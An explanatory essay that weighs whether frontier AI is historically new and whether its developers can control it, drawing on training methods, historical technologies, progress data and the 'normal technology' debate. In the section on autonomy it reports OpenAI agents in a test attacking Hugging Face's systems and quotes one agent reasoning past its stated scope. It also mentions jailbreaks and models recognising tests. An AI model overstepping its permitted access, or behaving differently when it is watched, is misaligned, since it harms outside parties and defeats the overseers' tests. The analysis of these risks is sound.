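# Is frontier AI unprecedented, and can its developers fully control it?

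## How frontier AI is made and what is claimed about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. People often claim both that these systems are unlike anything in the history of technology and that the companies that build them cannot fully control them. Both claims rely on how the companies make the models, so this section explains that first.

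### From text to model

A language model is a very large calculation. Software splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses them to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

In pretraining, software takes a passage from a very large collection of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this with other passages an enormous number of times. Whatever helps predict the next token, such as grammar, chemistry or programming, tends to end up in the weights without anyone writing it in.

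Developers follow progress with a measure called perplexity. If the model gave the true tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and perplexity is the exponential of that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's models on text that it keeps out of training: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the true token (the geometric mean) went from 37% to 40% and then past 45%.

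Over the course of that seemingly small change, OpenAI's models went from holding a fluent conversation to reasoning usefully in written steps, and then to what the company calls transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those values. The figures come from the developer and hold only for its own test text, so they can't be used to compare companies. They do seem good enough to show that large, unexpected changes in ability can accompany a smooth curve.

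A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because its training text contains both patterns. Developers then train it further to make it more useful. In training by examples, often called fine-tuning, they apply much the same procedure to a far smaller set of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. In training by rewards, or reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may depend on which answer people preferred or on something checkable, such as whether code passes its tests.

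Reward training also produced "reasoning models", which write out a series of working steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the turning point to mid-2023, when the company first became confident, through a project called RLSlow, that such training would scale.

The company then deploys the model, and the weights normally stay fixed during deployment. For a chatbot, the company places written instructions before the user's message, and the model predicts a reply token by token. For an agent, software runs parts of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Pachocki writes that, three years after RLSlow, the models operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects.

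### Grown rather than built

In an ordinary program, by contrast, programmers write the instructions that produce its behavior. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver. The app does this because a programmer decided that it should, and wrote the lines that show the tip screen and add the tip to the bill. If the app charges the wrong tip, somebody can find the faulty line and change it. The example makes ordinary software look a little more predictable than it is, since big programs often surprise their programmers, but their faults can still be traced to particular lines.

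Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, contrasts this with a model that summarises a financial document. Nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it makes a mistake after a long run of accurate summaries. Suppose a summary leaves out a large debt. No line of code contains the mistake, even though the developers have every weight and can repeat every multiplication. They can add examples, change the rewards or reword the instructions, then run more documents through the model to see whether it does better.

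Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and Amodei compares the work to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species and supplies water, light and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news outlet Axios (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than they have with traditional software, and are "sort of growing" the model.

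| | What developers choose | What emerges without a design |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layout of the calculation, usually a variant of a standard design called the transformer | The internal mechanisms that turn an input into an output |
| Data | The broad type and amount of text | Knowledge and many abilities, some of which nobody foresaw |
| Examples and rewards | Answers to imitate and outcomes to score | Some dispositions, including behaviour in situations that no example covered |
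| Instructions | The text that comes before the user's request | The way the model applies that text to an unusual case |

The entries in the right-hand column are not equally certain. Few people dispute that the internal mechanisms emerge, and OpenAI's history supports the same claim about abilities. It is harder to establish that dispositions emerge. Amodei thought that training could produce an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power without anyone intending either. He conceded that nobody had solid evidence of this from real use, and he sympathised with readers who found the theoretical arguments unconvincing. He was writing before July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company.

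A trait can also move from one column to the other. GPT-4 turned out to make good use of a chain of thought. OpenAI noticed this and deliberately trained the next generation for it, which led to reasoning models. "Grown" describes how such a trait first appears, but developers who then train for it may be more like a breeder selecting for a useful trait than a gardener.

### The worry before the models

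People were uneasy about controlling thinking machines long before anyone could train a frontier AI system. Turing (1951) discussed such machines on a BBC radio programme in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his remarks from that year, in which he reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. He allowed that people might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but still expected the human species to feel greatly humbled. Part of the danger, for Turing, was this loss of standing, which turning off the power would not prevent.

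In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) describes game-playing programs of a kind that IBM had developed for checkers. The simplest kind scored each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win and their mobility, each with a fixed weight. A learning program periodically stopped playing and analyzed the record of past games to find which weights went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, it was clearly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

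One can dispute that, because losing at checkers is a minor loss of control and the programmer could still shut the program down. He had also supplied the list of factors himself. But the program's tactics still surprised him, even though it was simple compared with a model that has billions of weights.

Wiener's larger argument concerns speed. He granted that people can, in principle, understand any machine they make, but argued that they may do so long after it has finished its task. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills up with unsaleable bottles and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the machines at any time, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener therefore advised people who cannot intervene in time to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a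 machine is the one they really want. He also held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. His only support for this was an analogy with a clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master, which proves little about machines.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected the machine to have vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of the brain would explain its behaviour in part. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant able to far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people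 need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because the makers would depend on the machine for the method of controlling it. Good nevertheless believed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

### Three claims and the argument that joins them

In the current debate the worry usually arrives as a bundle of three claims:

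1. Frontier AI is historically new (the novelty claim).
2. Its developers do not understand it in detail (the opacity claim).
3. Its developers cannot fully control it (the control claim).

VandeHei and Allen make all three claims within a few lines. They write that leading companies have never before set up entire divisions to understand their own creations, that the developers do not know exactly how their AI thinks, and that the developers admit they cannot fully control it "because they don't fully understand it". The columnists draw that causal link themselves, and the people they quote make narrower claims. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says that nobody fully understands the consequences of such capable AI, meaning its effects on the world. Mallen says that developers have less power to design behaviour than they used to.

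Pachocki puts the opacity claim in a heading of his essay, "Intellect we don't fully understand". Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes him as believing that no lab has solved "alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and what its developers want it to do.) His judgement is about pace, so someone could agree with it and still think that a slower industry would keep control.

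The argument that developers cannot fully control frontier AI has three steps, each of which could fail. First, frontier AI is new because training rather than design produces its inner workings. Second, because it is new in this way, its developers do not understand it in detail. Third, because they do not understand it in detail, they cannot fully control it.

Whether frontier AI is unprecedented depends on what we compare it with, and in what respect. Amodei limits his claim to the lack of understanding of AI, which he calls essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Testing that claim means examining how well the makers of earlier technologies understood them at the time.

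Being new does not by itself make a system hard to understand. Programmers understand a delivery app they released this morning, while a biologist who grows a bacterial colony cannot predict its exact structure, even though such colonies are ancient. The training process makes a model hard to understand, and would do so even if something earlier in history had come about the same way. The claim that models are opaque could therefore be true even if the claim that they are unprecedented is false. Interpretability research tests the opacity claim directly by trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

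The argument depends mostly on the step from "not understood" to "not controllable". One reason to accept that step is that a guarantee has to cover situations nobody has tried. A programmer can often work out from the code what will happen in an untried case, but a model's developer has mainly test results, which cover only what the testers thought of. Amodei gives the example of a jailbreak, an input that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers can discover one only by happening on it while trying inputs, so tests that find no jailbreaks don't show that none remain.

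A footnote in the same essay offers a counterpoint to this step. It lists systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and human brain development, and says that people sometimes control them. Gardeners, for example, get vines to climb trellises without knowing in detail how vines grow. Much then depends on what "control" means. Full control is the ability to guarantee that a system always stays within the limits its developers set, and opacity directly undermines that ability. Practical control is the ability to keep violations of those limits rare, small and correctable. Opacity is less of an obstacle to practical control, because a developer can often notice an error and train against it without being able to explain it. How well this works depends on how fast errors occur and how much damage each one does.

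The control claim also has support that doesn't depend on opacity. Wiener's factory owner could have had complete drawings of all his machines and still gone bankrupt, because he set the wrong target and learned the result too late.

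## What would make a technology unprecedented

People who call frontier AI unprecedented usually mean at least one of five things: its makers can't explain how it works (opacity), it chooses its own means to an end (autonomy), it does many unrelated kinds of work (generality), it improves very fast, or it helps build its own successors.

Each of these could be a difference of degree, meaning that earlier technologies had less of the same property, or a difference of kind, meaning that none of them had it. The distinction matters when people use history to predict how AI will go. The history of steam engines or drugs is at least a rough guide to the effects of a property that frontier AI only has more of, but it contains no example of what a new property does.

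### Opacity

In April 2025 Amodei called the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This is false if it means people had never before relied on something they couldn't explain.

Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. He knew roughly why the piston moved. Cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. But he had no theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do. Sadi Carnot published the first serious account of that limit in 1824, though he still thought heat was a kind of fluid. By then, engineers had spent 112 years improving engines, mostly by trial and measurement.

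Medicine has starker cases of people using something before they understood how it worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was 1971 before the pharmacologist John Vane showed that the drug stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since 1846, and researchers still disagree about how it causes unconsciousness. Outside medicine, breeders reshaped animals and crops for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of genes.

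| Technology | In use from | Explanation found | What people relied on in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1824, for the limit on its efficiency | Coal burned and water raised |
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | Still incomplete | The patient's breathing, pulse and reaction to pain |
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971 | The effects of known doses |
| Selective breeding | Prehistory | 1866 (Mendel), widely noticed only in 1900 | The traits of parents and offspring |

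Amodei concedes part of this in his footnote about economies and brain development. A narrower claim still holds. With a language model, nobody can explain the product itself, although its developers can read every number in it. Newcomen and Bayer understood their products fairly well, though they lacked a theory of the natural process involved. A chemist in 1899 could write down the structure of aspirin, but nobody could explain how it worked in the body.

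Breeding fits this contrast badly, because a sheepdog is partly a human product and is hard to explain. But its breeder could not read its genes. A better counterexample to the narrower claim is another item in Amodei's footnote, the cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules of John Conway's Game of Life (1970) fit in a few lines. People found patterns that crawl across its grid, which Conway had not put there, and often the only way to learn what a large starting pattern will do is to run it. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, are older still. Amodei dates them to more than 70 years ago and says that for decades they were conventionally seen as inscrutable "black boxes".

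So an artefact can be fully readable and still opaque, as some were long before frontier AI. Relying on such an artefact for important work is new, since no one relied on the Game of Life that way. This reliance was still limited in 2025, when Amodei noted that opacity kept AI out of many high-stakes uses, such as mortgage assessments in places where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. In this respect, frontier AI differs in kind from steam engines and drugs, but only in degree from older neural networks.

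Full access to the numbers inside a model is also an advantage. Researchers can stop a model, rewind it and run it again with one number changed, which a pharmacologist in 1950 could not do with a patient. This access is part of why Amodei could bet on reliable diagnosis of models within five to ten years, whereas it took 72 years to explain how aspirin works.

Drug companies had divisions for understanding their own products more than a century ago, although VandeHei and Allen call AI companies the first to have them. By 1897 Heinrich Dreser was running a pharmacology laboratory at Bayer, where he tested both aspirin and heroin. Bayer began selling heroin as a cough medicine in 1898, so having such a division does not guarantee that a company understands the dangers of what it sells.

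Pharmacologists study what a known molecule does to a body, while an interpretability team studies the product itself. That difference supports a narrower version of the columnists' claim. But much of the work of understanding AI doesn't involve looking inside the model. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, the companies test a model as one would test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does, and a drug trial works in much the same way.

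### Autonomy and generality

Machines have long chosen their own means, within limits. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788 opened and closed a valve automatically, and Wiener's checkers programs found moves that surprised their makers. In both cases the designer had fixed the possible actions in advance, so a checkers program couldn't, for example, move a piece off the board.

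An agent with a command line has no such list, because it can write a new program and run it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to solve a coding benchmark. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent's written reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Machines have always broken rules through faults, but it is much harder to find one before language models that stated a rule and then gave a reason for ignoring it, whether or not that reason was the real cause. This looks like a difference in kind from earlier machines, but it is ordinary behavior in employees, whom people also try to control.

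How long an agent can keep making choices is a matter of degree. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of a late 2026 experiment in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subagents (agents that work for another agent) for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, windows and login screen. The article gives only the company's account of one run and does not report how many such runs fail.

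Earlier technologies were also general. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it spread through most of the economy, from lighting to trains, and prompted further inventions. AI's resemblance to such technologies is one reason some writers call it a "normal technology". Computers went further in the late 1940s because one machine could run any program. But someone had to write each program, whereas the user of a frontier model can often just describe the task.

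The range of tasks that one AI model can do is now very wide. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted (protein shells that can carry a gene therapy into the body). Fable scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version, and beat most AI systems built to control robots.

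This range has gaps. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. If generality means being able to do whatever a person can do at a desk, frontier AI can do much of that work but not all of it. This makes it much more general than any earlier machine, but the difference is one of degree.

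### Speed

It is hard to say whether AI is improving faster than anything before it without a measure that also fits pyramids and explosives. The research group AI Impacts devised one. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, the group looked for "discontinuities", moments when a technology leapt far ahead of its own past trend. It measured each leap in years:

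size of the leap = (new value − last value) / (previous progress per year) − (years since the last value)

If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers counted discontinuities of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

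They examined 38 trends in 21 case studies, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

| | All (10 years or more) | Large (100 years or more) | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust leaps. The first nuclear weapons are the best known. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times.

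Huge leaps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. AI Impacts (2019) treats that figure as a loose upper bound on how common such leaps are, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain them, which heavily skewed the sample. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a stricter review would keep a third of them, or 8% of the total.

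Two of the trends AI Impacts checked were about AI itself, and neither contained even a ten-year leap. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition around 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known competition, although that comparison had only two earlier years of data. The kind of measure also seems to matter. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 13 had a discontinuity. Of six trends closer to what a product is for, only two did, and neither had a large one. These samples are small, but the difference makes sense, because it's easier to push one feature to an extreme than to make the whole product much more useful.

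The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is the closest thing to a single trend for frontier AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The top score rose from 142.7 in December 2024, with OpenAI's o1, to 162.5 in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5.

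One can apply the AI Impacts formula to o1, which came half a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 12.7 points higher. At 6 points a year, that is about 2.1 years of progress in half a year, a leap of roughly 1.6 years. The best score had risen by only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate the leap is just under four years. Both figures are far short of the ten years needed to make the list, so the arrival of reasoning models, probably the biggest change in AI since ChatGPT, would not have qualified.

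A change of pace describes it better, and other technologies have changed pace before. The record operating temperature for superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new family of them was discovered, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The increase from 6 index points to 14 is modest by comparison, but index points are less fixed than degrees, because combining the same test results on a different scale could make the curve look straighter or more bent.

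The speed-up doesn't appear on every measure either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four records and checked which best predicted the later part. The index, a set of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models can complete half the time all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth record, from a test that allows five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating records mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which makes it easy to train models on them using rewards.

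AI may come closest to being the fastest-improving technology ever in how quickly its price falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. They range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 24.5-fold on another, and Epoch's range is 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level. The usual symbol of fast progress is the growth in transistors per chip that made computers cheap. That number doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Transistor counts and prices measure different things, and the estimates for AI are too far apart to settle on one, but even the lowest is well above the rate for transistors.

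Speed is always a matter of degree, but it matters for control because rapid change limits how much experience people can build up with a technology. Doctors could use aspirin from 1899 to 1971 without an explanation of how it worked because the molecule stayed the same, so each decade of use added to what they knew. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between December 2025 and July 2026. Some of what developers learn about one model applies to the next, but they have to test again to find out how much. The tests also become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take only months to master evaluations meant to stay hard for years.

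### Building its own successors

Tools have always helped make better tools. A lathe cuts the screws for a more accurate lathe, and for decades chip designers have used software that runs on the previous generation of chips.

The compiler is a closer precedent. A compiler is a program that translates what a programmer writes into instructions that a computer can run. In 1962, two programmers at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself, so that it could translate its own text. If programmers add a trick to such a compiler that makes the programs it translates run faster, they can have it translate its own text and get a faster compiler. If they keep translating the compiler with itself, after a round or two they get exactly the same program every time, and any further gain needs a person with another idea. Lathes and chips also need people's ideas to keep improving. Frontier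 AI would differ in kind from all of these if the models supplied the ideas, as Good's intelligence explosion requires.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. In June 2026 it said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software. That code includes programs used in training, but not a model's weights, which nobody writes, so The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* is easy to misread. In September the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people supervised the work.

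Outside tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which an AI system must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about the highest level the test can measure fifteen months later. But rerunning someone's experiment is much easier than thinking of a good one, and Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

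OpenAI has made a comparable statement about its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's November 2026 safety report, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with that rating.

Even a very large share of the work need not mean a very large gain in speed. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of the code at Anthropic, the human review of that code became the bottleneck. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

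overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes half the time needed to develop a new model, and that Claude does 80% of the coding instantly. This eliminates 40% of the total time (p is 0.4 and s is infinite), so the whole job goes about 1.7 times faster. If Claude did all of the coding instantly, the job would go twice as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to take over nearly everything, including reviewing the work and choosing what to try next.

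For now, this looks like a difference of degree from compilers and chip-design software. But it is the most likely of the five to become a difference of kind, because there is no obvious reason why the share of research that Claude leads should stop at a quarter.

### What an argument from history needs

People who argue about controlling AI often predict how it will turn out from how a similar technology did. The past cases they use are called a reference class, and the answer can depend heavily on which cases they pick. For example, the AI Impacts data can give very different estimates of how likely AI is to make a huge, sudden leap. The estimate is 32% if one counts trends with a large, robust leap somewhere in their recorded history, 1.4% if one counts new data points, and zero if one looks only at the two trends about AI. All three figures are correct, and the data don't show which one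 to use.

Examining the causes of past technological leaps helps more than finding a better number to measure them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reviews the ten events behind the largest leaps, which look similar on a graph but had different causes. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered physical process and an enormous budget. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as crossing by ship because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they had the range to cross. The SS Great Eastern, which seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was built mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea.

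It took around forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship than the Great Eastern, whereas the new superconductors began a period of much faster progress. No one could have predicted this difference from the size of the leaps alone, but someone who knew their causes would have had a decent chance, since a newly discovered family of materials leaves a lot more to find, while the Great Eastern had trouble filling its holds. Grace even argues that people could have predicted the sudden jump in speed that came with intercontinental missiles, because rockets were improving faster than planes and any rocket able to cross an ocean has to be very fast.

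Surgeons learned to control ether without understanding how it worked. Whether developers can do the same with an opaque model depends on why the surgeons succeeded. Ether is the same substance every time, and it acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Its effects show within minutes, and an overdose harms one patient.

Frontier AI shares some of this. A chatbot's mistake in a summary is usually small and somebody can spot it, so the surgeons' experience is some reason for optimism about such mistakes. It is a much weaker reason for optimism about deception, because a model, unlike ether, may recognise that it is being tested. Amodei compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. According to the OpenAI report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

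## The comparison with electricity and the internet

People who expect AI to stay under control usually compare it with electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest version of their argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025.

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. The paper uses "normal" for a description of AI today (a tool rather than a humanlike mind), a prediction (its effects will arrive over decades and people will stay in charge), and a prescription (we should treat it as a tool we can control). Someone could accept the description and reject the prediction, or think the prediction will come true only if people follow the prescription.

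Narayanan and Kapoor's core argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) is that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many chances to intervene along the way. They admit that this sounds almost tautological to anyone who already agrees. They don't deny that AI has new properties, but they assume it is similar enough to earlier technologies for the old patterns to hold, unless someone produces specific evidence that they don't.

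### From a new method to a changed economy

Their first premise is that AI methods, the products that use them and the adoption of those products move at different speeds. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. That took over two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for a public road.

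Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, divides the path into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably |
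| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

The second premise is that organisations and safety demands limit adoption. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety. Their example is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The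 tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

On this view, opacity slows adoption. A hospital that can't tell what a model relies on has good reason to test it for a long time before trusting it with patients. So opacity stops developers from giving guarantees, but it also delays the model's use for important tasks, at least when the buyer is careful.

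### Power and ordinary control

The third premise is that more capability leads to a loss of control only if it first leads to more power, so people can intervene at either step. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans have a lot of it because of their knowledge and tools, since our biology hardly differs from that of ancestors who had very little. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they would withhold power from it. Those who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that anyone can do this with a very capable system, so they try to give it the right goals instead.

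They also expect very few real-world tasks in which AI would have a decisive lead over people who can use AI themselves. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation. They expect no such lead in forecasting political events or in persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained humans are already close to the best that anyone could do in both tasks.

The fourth premise is that control takes many ordinary forms. Narayanan and Kapoor reject leaving every safety decision to the model's training. They also reject having a person approve every action, because either that person soon starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. Most of the methods they recommend come from older kinds of engineering.

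If an agent pays refunds for a shop, the principle of least privilege means it can reach the refund system and nothing else. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the hourly total passes a limit, and a fail-safe prevents the agent from paying anyone if it crashes. Staff monitor it for strange payments as they happen, and an auditor periodically checks whether it is paying the right people. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, for example that the payment software can never send the same refund twice.

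All of this works even if nobody knows why the model approved a refund. Formal verification offers a guarantee, but only about the payment software, so the model can still approve a refund for someone who doesn't deserve one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to pay for such controls because badly controlled products fail. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. They concede that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove which harms a recommendation algorithm causes. Their analysis also excludes military AI, which is a large exception.

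"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that controlling AI needs neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. It opposes limiting powerful models to a few licensed companies, which it argues would concentrate power and create single points of failure. It favors resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm.

### Forty years of electric motors

The comparison with electricity draws on *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't pass half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity didn't respond strongly until the 1920s, about forty years after the power station opened.

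The way steam-powered factories worked explains the delay. One large engine turned a long iron shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the power. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. A factory could then be a single storey with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one machine no longer stopped a whole floor. But this layout required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait. Managers also had to work out how to run these factories. David estimated that the growth in motors could account, statistically,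 for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

ChatGPT spread much faster than that. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. But someone who asks one question a week counts as a user, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to look at hours of use. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey's researchers estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

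Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. If so, people would need to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%, unless they reorganised the work. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but they were expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than computers if one counts how intensively people use it.

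The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured with the same version of the question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. That is about six points a year, nearly three times the pace of electric motors. The comparison is skewed in AI's favor, because David's figure is a share of all factory power, while the Census figure counts a whole firm even if it uses AI for one small job. Many of those firms may be at the same early stage as factories that had only one electric motor in 1899.

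The strongest objection to this use of history comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors could use ChatGPT without a hospital committee's approval, and in one study 76% of them used it for clinical decisions. In a survey of legal professionals, the share using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

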